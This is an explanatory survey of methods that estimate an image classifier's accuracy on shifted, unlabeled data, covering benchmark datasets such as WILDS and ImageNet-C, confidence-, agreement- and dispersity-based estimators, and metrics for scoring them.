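# Comparing methods that estimate a classifier's accuracy on shifted data without labels

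## Estimating accuracy without labels and the shifted data used to test it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or tissue scans, into a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy is the share of examples it sorts correctly, so measuring it requires labels, which give the right answer for each example. Developers usually hold back part of their labeled data and measure accuracy on that part. The result is a good guide to later performance as long as the later data resemble the development data, but often they do not. When a hospital changes its stains or an ecologist moves a camera, accuracy changes by an amount that is unknown because labeling the new data is slow and expensive. Over the past several years, researchers have proposed many methods for estimating the new accuracy from the unlabeled data alone. This task is also called out-of-distribution performance prediction.

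*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem formally. The method is given a fixed, trained classifier f, a labeled validation set from the distribution of the training data (the source data), and an unlabeled set of inputs from another distribution (the target data). The unknown is the target accuracy, the probability that f(x) = y when the pair (x, y) comes from the target distribution. An estimator uses the classifier's behavior on the target inputs, such as its confidence or its agreement with a second classifier, to produce an estimate of that accuracy or a score that should rise and fall with it.

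A tumor detector shows how much accuracy can fall on shifted data. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on small patches of lymph-node tissue from three Dutch hospitals to predict whether the center of each patch contained tumor. Its accuracy was 93.2% on other patches from the same hospitals, but 70.3% on patches from another hospital, which they chose because its patches looked the most distinctive. Half the patches in that test contained tumor, so random guessing would score 50%. When Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the difficulty of the patches alone doesn't explain the drop.

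The drop varied too much between hospitals and training runs for a standard correction to have predicted it. At a third hospital, also absent from training, the same kind of network reached 84.9%, although Koh and colleagues had used that hospital's labels to decide when to stop training, which biases the figure upward. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, accuracy at the 70.3% hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A pathologist there would need to arrive at an estimate near 70% using the detector, its validation score of 93.2% and plenty of unlabeled slides.

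### Kinds of shift and the limit on every estimator

P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each class occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of a class given the input. Three kinds of change matter here.

- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. A new stain alters the colors of the patches, but tissue of a given appearance is as likely to be tumor as before.
- **Label shift:** P(y) changes, while the inputs within each class, P(x|y), look the same. A camera by a waterhole photographs more impala than a camera in the forest, and the impala themselves look no different.
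- **Concept shift:** P(y|x) changes. Some ecologists, Koh and colleagues note, give one animal's name to every frame in a burst of photographs, including frames it has already left, and others label frame by frame. The same empty frame is then "ocelot" in one archive and "empty" in another, and a classifier that moved between the archives would meet concept shift.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate target error from errors on the source data when the shift is known to be covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, one weights each source error by the ratio of target to source P(x), and the weighted average equals the target error. Under label shift, one uses the ratio of target to source P(y) instead. The covariate shift method also requires that every target input could have occurred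 in the source data, which may well not be true of heavily blurred photographs.

Unlabeled data may not be enough to tell which recipe applies. In an invented example, half the source patches contain tumor, and 90% of tumor patches and 30% of healthy ones are dark. A detector that calls every dark patch a tumor is 80% accurate on this data. At a new hospital, the share of dark patches rises from 60% to 84%. Either covariate shift or label shift could cause this rise, and the unlabeled patches would look the same. Under covariate shift, a dark patch still has a 75% chance of being tumor and a pale one an 87.5% chance of being healthy, so accuracy is 77%. Under label shift, tumor patches must now make up 90% of the total, and accuracy is 88%.

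Garg and colleagues prove the general version. Even if we know the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if an assumption about the shift leaves exactly one possible P(y|x) there. If more than one remains, some classifier's accuracy differs between them. It follows (their Corollary 1) that no estimator works for every kind of shift without assumptions about the classifier. More unlabeled data would not help, because the result already assumes that the distribution of target inputs is known. Every estimator rests on an assumption, often unstated, and testing the estimator on many datasets shows how often that assumption roughly holds.

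### The test data

Testing an estimator requires the true accuracy, so the target sets in these studies have labels, which the researcher withholds from the estimator. The estimator gets the target inputs and returns a number. The researcher then uses the labels to compute the true accuracy and check how far off the estimate was, or whether the scores were in the right order. Garg and colleagues follow the rule of withholding labels strictly. They object to methods that first fit a regression on other, labeled target sets, because someone deploying a classifier may have no such sets.

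The table lists the main collections. Its counts come from Yu and colleagues, except those in the BREEDS row, which come from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020). Many of the rows use source data from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, two standard sets of labeled photographs.

| Collection | What shifts | Classes | Source training examples | Target examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 10 | 50,000 | 19 types × 50,000 |
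| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 19 types × 5 severities × 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Re-collection | 10 | 50,000 | 2,021 and 2,000 (two versions) |
| ImageNet-V2 | Re-collection | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 3 versions × 10,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Style | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | About 50,000 |
| PACS | Style | 7 | 9,991 in all, over four styles | Each style in turn |
| DomainNet | Style | 345 | 586,920 in all, over six styles | Two styles at a time |
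| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 2 | 302,436 | 85,054 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 182 | 129,809 | 42,791 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 62 | 76,863 | 22,108 |
| BREEDS (four tasks) | New subclasses | 13, 30, 17 and 26 | ImageNet photos of some subclasses | ImageNet photos of the other subclasses |
| Waterbirds | Worst subgroup | 2 | 4,795 | 642 |
| CelebA | Worst subgroup | 2 | 162,770 | 180 |
| CheXpert | Worst subgroup | 2 | 167,093 | 661 |

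Corruptions are the standard synthetic shift, meaning one that researchers make by altering existing images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that add 15 kinds of damage to a photograph, from the families of noise, blur, weather and digital artifacts, each at five severities. They added one extra kind per family, which makes 19 kinds and 95 target sets. Researchers can produce many test sets with known labels this way with very little effort, which is probably why corruptions dominate the older comparisons. They are also a fairly easy test for estimators, because damaging every photograph in the set changes neither the labels nor the mix of classes. The test therefore doesn't penalize an estimator for assuming a stable class mix. The 95 sets also share the same underlying photographs, so they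 provide less independent evidence than 95 sets of different photographs would.

Natural shifts come from newly collected data. The mildest come from attempts to collect the same dataset twice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) created CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 by returning to the original image sources and repeating the original labeling procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. The three versions of ImageNet-V2 differ only in how readily paid annotators had picked each image as an example of its class. On the version that best matched the original set in this respect, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average, and on the version with the most readily picked images it rose by 2.1. Accuracy therefore differs by about 14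 points between these two versions, even though the images have no visible damage for an estimator to detect.

However, classifiers kept nearly the same ranking on ImageNet-V2 as on the original ImageNet. Recht and colleagues found that, for models from AlexNet (2012) to the best of 2018, accuracy on the closest-matching version of ImageNet-V2 was about 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points. Ranking the models by source accuracy therefore gives nearly the right order without an estimator, so ImageNet-V2 is a weak test of how well estimators rank models and a much better test of their numerical estimates.

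Style shifts are larger. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, collected independently of the original photographs. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Researchers train on three styles and use the fourth as the target, rotating which style is held out. DomainNet is used similarly, but it has six styles, including infographics and quick doodles, and researchers hold out two at once.

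The field data come mostly from the WILDS collection, which includes the tumor patches under the name Camelyon17. In iWildCam, the classifier names the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the 48 test cameras are all different from the 243 training cameras. Lighting, vegetation and the animals present vary from camera to camera, so the data have both covariate shift and label shift. In FMoW, the classifier identifies the land use in a satellite image. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. Some regions, including Africa, have far fewer images than others, which adds a subpopulation shift, a change in which subgroups appear or how common they are.

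Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only datasets on which performance fell substantially, and left out real shifts that did little harm. An estimator that raises too many false alarms may therefore look better on WILDS than it would in practice. For some datasets, another measure also matters more than accuracy. On iWildCam, average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but macro F1, which weights rare species equally with common ones, fell from 47.0 to 31.0, a loss that even a perfect estimate of accuracy would mostly miss.

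BREEDS gives the source and target data entirely different subgroups of each class, without altering any image or collecting new ones. Santurkar and colleagues grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones and randomly split the original classes in each group between source and target. A classifier might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. The four tasks have between 4 and 20 subclasses per broad class. The accuracy of standard networks fell by more than 30% in most cases. Annotators on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk did an easier version of the task, with two broad classes at a time. They lost very little accuracy, so the images are still recognizable as members of their classes.

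The last three rows of the table use a single subgroup, one on which the classifier does poorly, as the whole target set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training was 97.3% accurate on average and 60.0% accurate on its worst group. They also tested CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognize blond hair and only 1,387 training images show blond men. Accuracy there was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. In both datasets the network can rely on a cue, the background or the person's sex, that usually matches the right answer but is misleading in the rare group.

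Yu and colleagues use waterbirds on land, blond men, and ill women from the CheXpert chest X-rays as target sets. Each set contains a single true class, so a perfect classifier would give the same answer for every image. An estimator that treats an even spread of predictions over the classes as a sign of accuracy would wrongly rate that classifier below one that spread its predictions evenly. The sets are also small. With 180 portraits of blond men and a true accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone moves the measured accuracy by about 7 points either way, compared with about 1 point for the 10,000 images of an ImageNet-V2 version.

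## The estimators and what each one computes

Most estimators start from the same material. For each input, a neural network computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities for n target inputs and k classes form the prediction matrix, which has a row for each input and a column for each class. Confidence estimators use each row separately. Estimators based on the spread of predictions also compare the columns. The other estimators need more than this matrix, such as a second network or the classifier's features, which are the numbers in its last layer before the logits.

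Some estimators return a score instead of an accuracy, and researchers usually convert the score with a regression. They alter labeled source images in many ways, compute the score and the true accuracy on each altered set, and fit a line through the results. They then use the line to convert the target data's score into an estimated accuracy. This also assumes that a line fitted on blurred or recolored images holds for the target data.

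### Confidence

Average confidence is the mean of the highest probability in each row. It equals the accuracy if the classifier is calibrated on the target data, meaning that at every confidence level the same fraction of predictions is correct, such as 70% of those made with confidence 0.7. Neural networks are often overconfident, so researchers commonly apply temperature scaling first, which divides all logits by one constant chosen to match confidence to accuracy on the source validation set. This does not change the predicted classes, and the correction may not hold after a shift. A related method averages the negative entropy of each row, the sum of pⱼ log pⱼ, which gives a score rather than an accuracy and also depends on how the classifier divides probability among the classes it did not pick.

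Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for overconfidence with the source labels. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, take the fall in average confidence from source to target as a measure of the shift. In the simpler version, which they call DoC-Feat, the fall in confidence is itself the predicted fall in accuracy:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

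The same formula can be read as average target confidence minus the classifier's overconfidence on the source data. DoC therefore doesn't need a calibrated classifier, only one that is overconfident by the same amount before and after the shift. If temperature scaling has already made average source confidence equal to source accuracy, DoC and average confidence give the same number. In the other version, Guillory and colleagues fit a regression from the fall in confidence to the fall in accuracy over a group of labeled shifts, so the two no longer have to be equal. (A later variant, in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), computes a separate correction for each predicted class.)

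Average thresholded confidence (ATC), introduced by Garg and colleagues, counts examples instead of averaging. On the source validation set, it finds a threshold t such that the share of examples with confidence above t equals the classifier's accuracy. The estimate is the share of target examples with confidence above t. Garg and colleagues also run it with negative entropy in place of confidence, and the confidence and entropy versions appear in comparisons as ATC-MC and ATC-NE. Deng and Zheng (2021), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, had already counted examples above a threshold, but they set it by hand at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

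ATC's estimate is correct when the number of examples above the threshold t equals the number the classifier gets right, even if they are different examples. Every correct prediction below t must therefore be offset by a wrong one above it. Garg and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the totals still match after a shift. A linear classifier relies on both features of the input, one that always determines the class and one that only tends to go with it, like the background in Waterbirds. If the shift changes only how often the second feature matches the class, ATC-MC converges to the true accuracy. If the shift also removes the largest values of the first feature, which are farthest from the boundary between the classes, ATC overestimates accuracy.

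A small example shows how much these rules can differ. Suppose the source validation set has ten examples with confidences 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, and the classifier classifies eight correctly. Its confidences on ten target examples are 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.75, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40.

| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
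| Average confidence | Mean of the target confidences | 68% |
| DoC | 80% − (81.8% − 68%) | 66.2% |
| ATC, threshold 0.65 | 5 of 10 target examples above it | 50% |
| ATC, threshold 0.61 | 6 of 10 target examples above it | 60% |

Both ATC thresholds are valid, since any value between 0.60 and 0.70 leaves the required eight source confidences above it. A threshold of 0.69 would lower the estimate to 40%. With thousands of validation examples, neighboring confidences are normally so close that the choice matters much less. It could still matter for a very accurate classifier, whose threshold falls among its few least confident source examples, because a shift may push many target examples into that range. We can't tell from the twenty confidences which of the four estimates is closest to the true accuracy.

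Importance re-weighting also uses source labels and confidence. It sorts the source validation examples into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and averages these accuracies, weighting each by the share of target examples in its bin. This is the covariate shift calculation from the previous section, applied to the confidence score instead of the whole input. It works if predictions made with, say, 0.6 to 0.7 confidence are correct as often on the target data as on the source data.

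Each method assumes that a different relation between confidence and correctness still holds after the shift. Average confidence needs calibration at least on average, DoC needs a constant gap between average confidence and accuracy, ATC needs a constant threshold, and importance re-weighting needs constant accuracy within each bin.

### Energy and MaNo

Two further confidence estimators go back to the logits, because softmax loses information. Adding 5 to every logit of an input, for example, leaves all its probabilities unchanged. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, use the free energy of an input, which does change:

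energy = −T · log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

T is a positive constant. With T = 1 and two classes, logits of 5 and 0 give an energy of about −5.0, and logits of 1 and 0 give about −1.3. Energy is low when at least one logit is large, and the method relies on correctly classified inputs tending to have low energy. The simplest score of this kind is the average energy over the target set, and accuracy should fall as this average rises.

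Peng and colleagues mainly propose meta-distribution energy (MDE), which applies a softmax across the examples in the test set instead of across classes. MDE divides the exponential of each example's energy by the sum of these exponentials over the whole set, takes the negative logarithm, and averages the results. Adding the same amount to every example's energy leaves MDE unchanged, so it measures how unevenly energy is spread over the test set, whereas average energy measures how high it is. MDE also contains the logarithm of the number of examples, so its values are comparable only between test sets of the same size. To estimate accuracy from MDE, they fit a line on synthetic sets.

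MaNo, short for matrix norm, comes from Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*. Their starting point is that a logit's absolute size is proportional to the distance between the input's features and the boundary for that class. If the boundaries run through regions where few examples lie (the low-density separation assumption), inputs far from a boundary are more likely to be on the correct side. MaNo combines these distances in two steps. It first turns each row of logits into values q that add up to 1, and then computes

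score = (average of q⁴ over all n × k entries)^(1/4)

The fourth power makes large entries count for much more than small ones. A row with 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 0.656 to the sum, while a row with 0.5 and 0.5 contributes 0.125. The score can't be read as an accuracy, because its maximum depends on the number of classes. A classifier that assigns probability 1 to every prediction scores 0.56 with ten classes and 0.18 with a thousand.

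MaNo's first step exists because softmax exaggerates errors in the logits. It measures the classifier's overall confidence on the test set by averaging −log pⱼ over all entries of the prediction matrix. If the average is above 5, MaNo uses ordinary softmax. Otherwise, it replaces exp(z) with the much slower-growing 1 + z + z²/2, the first three terms of its series expansion. Xie and colleagues use this cutoff in all their experiments. The replacement rises again for logits below −1, so even a class with a very negative logit can receive a large value. This is consistent with treating the size of a logit as a distance, but q is then no longer a probability in the usual sense. MaNo needs neither source data nor labels, but it assumes that errors in the logits are moderate and don't badly disturb the order of the classes.

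### Agreement between models

Plain agreement requires a second network, trained on the same data from a different random seed. The accuracy estimate is the share of target examples on which the two networks predict the same class. The estimate depends only on the predicted classes, so temperature scaling does not affect it. Some papers call the method generalized disagreement equality, or GDE.

Agreement is easy to compute, and it equals accuracy when the networks are calibrated as a group on the target data. For example, suppose many networks differ only in their seeds, and for some input 80% of them predict "tumor" and 20% "healthy". Two networks picked at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the group is calibrated, 80% of the inputs that split the networks this way really are tumors, so a randomly picked network is correct with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which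 is also 0.68. When the shift causes all the networks to make the same mistake, the group is no longer calibrated, and agreement stays high while accuracy falls.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, replace the equality with a weaker assumption. On many shifts, the source and target accuracies of a collection of models lie close to a straight line, as they did for Recht and colleagues on ImageNet-V2. Baek and colleagues observed that the source and target agreements of pairs of networks then lie on nearly the same line. Accuracy on the target data requires labels and agreement doesn't, so one can find the line from agreements and use it for accuracies. The line is straight only after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The simpler version of the method, ALine-S, has three steps:

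1. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the source validation inputs and on the target inputs.
2. Fit the slope a and intercept b in Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
3. For each network, put its source accuracy into the same equation and solve for its target accuracy.

Suppose step 2 gives a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. A network with 90% source accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. The line maps this to 0.73, which corresponds to an estimated target accuracy of about 77%.

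ALine-D uses a network's own target predictions directly, whereas ALine-S uses them only through their effect on the line. For each pair of networks, ALine-D estimates the average probit target accuracy by subtracting the probit source agreement from the average probit source accuracy, multiplying the difference by a, and adding the probit target agreement. Each pair supplies one equation, and least squares then finds the accuracy of each network. The system has a unique solution only with three or more networks, since two networks supply one equation for two unknowns. The networks need not come from separate training runs. Baek and colleagues also apply the method to checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at intervals during training.

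This method assumes that accuracies and agreements lie on the same line, and the user can check part of that assumption without labels. If the agreements are widely scattered, the accuracies probably are too, and there is little reason to trust the estimate. But Baek and colleagues found that for random forests, nearest-neighbor classifiers and other models that aren't neural networks, the agreements can lie close to a line whose slope or intercept differs from that of the accuracy line, which this check can't detect.

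### Spread of predictions

A classifier that fails on shifted data often assigns most inputs to a few classes. If it does so with high confidence, confidence estimators don't detect the problem. Estimators in this family measure dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. They assume that the target classes are roughly balanced or, for some methods, that they occur in about the same proportions as in the source data.

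Class entropy, the most direct version, averages the rows of the prediction matrix into one vector m, the average probability of each class, and computes the entropy −Σ mⱼ log mⱼ. This entropy is highest when all classes are equally common and zero when every prediction falls in the same class. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant that counts predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities. Class entropy alone is a crude score because a classifier that gives every class the same probability for every input gets the maximum. Information maximization corrects this by subtracting the average entropy of the individual rows, so a high score requires confident predictions spread across the classes. Its abbreviation, IM, is also Garg and colleagues' abbreviation for importance re-weighting.

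The nuclear norm measures confidence and dispersity together. It is the sum of the prediction matrix's singular values, which measure the matrix's size along each of its independent directions. If all rows are identical, only one singular value is above zero. Confident predictions in several different classes produce several large singular values. Deng and colleagues divide the sum by its largest possible value, √(min(n, k) · n), so that test sets of different sizes give comparable scores between 0 and 1.

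*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) describes confidence optimal transport (COT), which estimates accuracy. COT assigns each of the n target examples one label from a pool of n labels that has the same class proportions as the source data. Giving an example the label j carries a penalty of 1 − pⱼ, where pⱼ is the classifier's probability for that label. COT chooses the assignment with the lowest total penalty, and the average penalty is the estimated error. If every example could take its most probable class, the estimated error would be one minus average confidence. But when the classifier predicts a class more often than it appears in the pool, some examples have to take less likely labels, which raises the estimated error. COT's estimated accuracy is therefore never higher than average confidence.

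The pool also provides some protection against extreme overconfidence. If a classifier puts 90% of the target examples in a class that makes up only 50% of them, at least 40% of its predictions must be wrong. Lu and colleagues prove that, if the class proportions are unchanged, COT's estimated error is at least half this minimum, here 20%, whatever the confidences are. The guarantee no longer holds if the proportions change. If tumor patches went from 50% to 90% of the data, COT would estimate a 40% error rate for a perfect detector.

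COTT, the thresholded form, takes its last step from ATC. A few examples with very high costs can distort an average. COTT therefore uses a threshold, chosen so that the share of source validation examples with a cost at or above it equals the source error. The estimated target error is the share of target examples with a cost at or above the same threshold. Both forms need far more computation than taking an average, because the time to find the best assignment grows with the cube of the number of examples. Lu and colleagues split large test sets into batches of at most 10,000 examples, which take about ten seconds each. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) builds the pool with equal class proportions instead of the source proportions, which changes the estimate whenever the source classes are unbalanced.

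SoftmaxCorr, from *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (2024), compares two k × k matrices. The first is PᵀP/n, where P is the prediction matrix. Its diagonal entries are large when predictions are confident, and its other entries are large when the classifier divides its probability between classes. The second matrix has the expected class proportions on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, which lies between 0 and 1. The expected proportions come from a large vision-language model, trained on images with text, that classifies the target images without any training on the task. SoftmaxCorr therefore depends on an outside model, as does FRAP, which is built around a foundation model.

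The following table applies these formulas to four target examples and two classes, with expected class proportions of one half each.

| Predictions on the four examples | Average confidence | Class entropy | Nuclear norm | COT accuracy | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, two in each class | 100% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Certain, all four in one class | 100% | 0 | 0.71 | 50% | 0.71 |
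| 50% for each class, every time | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.71 |

Average confidence gives the same score to the first and second rows, and class entropy does so for the first and third. The other three estimators distinguish the first row from both of the others. Of those two, the nuclear norm gives a better score to the classifier that puts everything in one class, while COT and SoftmaxCorr score them equally.

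The dispersion score has a similar name but is computed from features. It groups the target examples by predicted class, averages the features in each group, and measures how far these averages lie from the overall average. The assumption is that a network that still recognizes the classes keeps their features apart. The score does not measure how evenly the predictions are spread across classes, so it is arguably closer to MaNo than to class entropy.

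### Invariance, proxy tasks and distances

The remaining estimators measure something that should rise and fall with accuracy. Neighborhood invariance makes several altered copies of each target input, for example by cropping or recoloring an image, and runs the classifier on all of them. For each input, it finds the share of copies that receive the most common predicted class, then averages these shares over all inputs to get the score. This assumes that the alterations don't change the correct class and that a classifier with unstable predictions is more often wrong. A classifier that gives every input the same class would get a perfect score, whatever its accuracy.

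Rotation prediction uses a proxy task that needs no human labels. The method rotates each target image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has a network predict which rotation was applied. A regression fitted on labeled sets then relates the network's rotation accuracy to classification accuracy. In the original method, the network learns both tasks, so an existing classifier needs retraining. Guillory and colleagues instead keep the classifier's features fixed and train only a rotation predictor on top of them. Both versions are useful only if a shift that makes rotations harder to recognize also makes classes harder to recognize. It's hard to see why that would hold for images with no natural upright position, such as tissue patches and satellite photographs.

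Projection norm trains a second network on the target inputs, using the original classifier's predictions as the labels. Baek and colleagues summarize the score as the distance between the two networks. A large distance means that fitting those predictions required very different parameters, which is taken as a sign of low accuracy. The distance has no natural conversion into percentage points, so estimating accuracy from it requires a regression.

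Self-training ensembles estimate accuracy by trying to identify individual errors. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) train several check models on the labeled source data and flag each target example on which the models' majority vote differs from the classifier's prediction. The first round usually misses errors that the check models share with the classifier, so the next round adds the flagged examples to the training data at a low weight, labeled with the majority's class. The new check models then vote on the entire target set again. The default is five rounds with five models. The estimated accuracy is the share of target examples left unflagged after the last round. The flagged examples form a list of probable errors, which few other estimators provide.

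Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that depends on three conditions. The check models must rarely be wrong where the classifier is right. They must mostly disagree with it on the examples already flagged. On its other errors, they must be either correct or divided among themselves. No condition is about the type of shift, but the shift largely determines whether the third one holds. One version of the method varies the check models by starting them from different random values. Another trains a single network to make source and target features look alike and uses its checkpoints as the check models. That version can go wrong when the source and target have different class proportions, because matching the two sets of features as a whole may then line up different classes. Both versions must be rerun from the start for every new target set.

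Dataset distances compare the source and target inputs without looking at predictions at all. Deng and Zheng describe each dataset by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features and compute the Fréchet distance between the two:

distance = ‖μₛ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Σₛ + Σₜ − 2(ΣₛΣₜ)^(1/2))

The letters s and t stand for source and target, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the mean shifts from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2, the distance is 2. To turn the distance into an accuracy, Deng and Zheng create many labeled sets by replacing the backgrounds of source images and applying changes such as rotation and brightness. They then fit either a line or a small neural network. Guillory and colleagues test other distances for the same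 purpose, including one based on how well a separate classifier tells source features from target features.

These methods assume that accuracy falls steadily with distance, but distance does not distinguish shifts that raise accuracy from shifts that lower it. They would predict a drop on the version of ImageNet-V2 where accuracy rose, because that version is also some distance from the original.

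### What each estimator needs

The next table lists what is needed to compute each estimator once. A regression from score to accuracy also needs labeled sets with known shifts. "Source labels" excludes labels used to train the original classifier and those used for optional temperature scaling.

| Estimator | Source labels | Other models | Extra training | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
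| Average confidence | No | No | No | No | Accuracy |
| DoC-Feat | Yes | No | No | No | Accuracy |
| ATC | Yes | No | No | No | Accuracy |
| Importance re-weighting | Yes | No | No | No | Accuracy |
| Average energy, MDE | No | No | No | No, but logits | Score |
| MaNo | No | No | No | No, but logits | Score |
| Plain agreement | No | One | Second network | No | Accuracy |
| ALine-S, ALine-D | Yes | Two or more for ALine-D | None if checkpoints exist | No | Accuracy |
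| Class entropy, information maximization | No | No | No | No | Score |
| Nuclear norm | No | No | No | No | Score |
| COT | Class proportions only | No | No | No | Accuracy |
| COTT | Yes | No | No | No | Accuracy |
| SoftmaxCorr | No | Vision-language model | No | No | Score |
| Dispersion score | No | No | No | Yes | Score |
| Neighborhood invariance | No | No | No | No | Score |
| Rotation prediction | No | No | Rotation predictor | Yes | Score |
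| Projection norm | No | One | Second network | No, but parameters | Score |
| Self-training ensembles | Yes, with the training inputs | Several | Every round | No | Accuracy |
| Fréchet distance | No, but source inputs | No | No | Yes | Score |

Limited access to the classifier can narrow the choice further. A hospital that buys a tumor detector may receive a probability for each patch but no logits, features or training data. It could compute average confidence, class entropy or the nuclear norm from the probabilities alone. With a labeled sample of patches from the detector's source hospitals, it could also use DoC, ATC and COTT. If the detector returned only "tumor" or "healthy", the hospital could use only neighborhood invariance, class entropy computed from counts of predicted classes, and agreement with a second detector, if it could get one trained on the same data.

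## How an estimator is scored

An estimator can be good for one decision and useless for another, and each common measure of an estimator's success suits only some decisions. A hospital with one tumor detector needs to know whether it is good enough to use. A hospital choosing among ten detectors wants the one that works best on its own slides. A company running one detector at forty sites wants to find the site where it performs worst, so that it can check there first.

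### Error in percentage points

The measure for the first decision is mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between estimated and true accuracy across classifiers and target sets. An estimator that is off by +4, −1 and +7 points on three target sets has an MAE of 4 points. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages over network designs, random seeds and stages of training, so its figures mix finished networks with partly trained ones.

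A low MAE still leaves some risks, partly because MAE counts overestimates and underestimates equally. If the hospital requires 80% accuracy, an estimate of 84% for a detector that is at 76% leads it to buy a bad detector, while an estimate of 76% for one that is at 84% leads it only to pass over a good one. The average can also be far from the error at any one site. FRAP, the estimator that Li and colleagues propose, has an MAE of 6.53 points over 18 groups of target sets, but the figure for individual groups ranges from 2.14 to 12.42.

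### Fit and order

MAE requires an estimate in percentage points, but many estimators return only a score. For these estimators, researchers measure how strongly the scores correlate with the true accuracies.

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line through the scores explains. At an R² of 0.9, the squared distances from the line add up to a tenth of the squared distances from the mean accuracy. Researchers fit the line to the true accuracies of the same target sets they are testing on, so R² describes the best possible line, which someone without labels couldn't find. R² also depends on the scale. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* applies the same probit transformation as ALine to scores and accuracies before fitting, so its R² values aren't directly comparable with values from untransformed data.

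Spearman's ρ uses only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between item i's rank by score and its rank by accuracy, and there are n items without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Yu and colleagues call an estimator effective on a dataset if its ρ is above 0.7. That is a fairly low bar, because for roughly bell-shaped data, someone using an estimator with a ρ of 0.7 to choose between two random models would pick the worse one about a quarter of the time. With a ρ of 0.95, they would do so about a tenth of the time.

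Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of models in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The weighted version, τ_w, gives more weight to pairs near the top of the ranking. A common choice is to weight the pair in places r and s by 1/r + 1/s. Suppose an estimator ranks five models correctly except for swapping two neighbors. Then ρ is 0.9 and τ is 0.8 wherever the swap occurs, but τ_w is 0.67 if the swap involves the best two models and 0.90 if it involves the worst two.

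Deng and colleagues report both ρ and τ_w in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, and the choice between the two metrics can change which estimator looks better. On their field datasets from WILDS and DomainNet, ATC has a slightly higher average ρ than DoC (0.551 vs. 0.547) but a lower average τ_w (0.391 vs. 0.416).

| Measure | What it compares | Best value | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|
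| MAE | Estimated and true accuracy | 0 points | Is this model good enough? |
| R² | Scores and accuracies around a fitted line | 1 | Could a line turn this score into an accuracy, and so show whether the model is good enough? |
| ρ over target sets | Two orders of sites | 1 | Which site is worst? |
| ρ over models | Two orders of models | 1 | Which model is best? |
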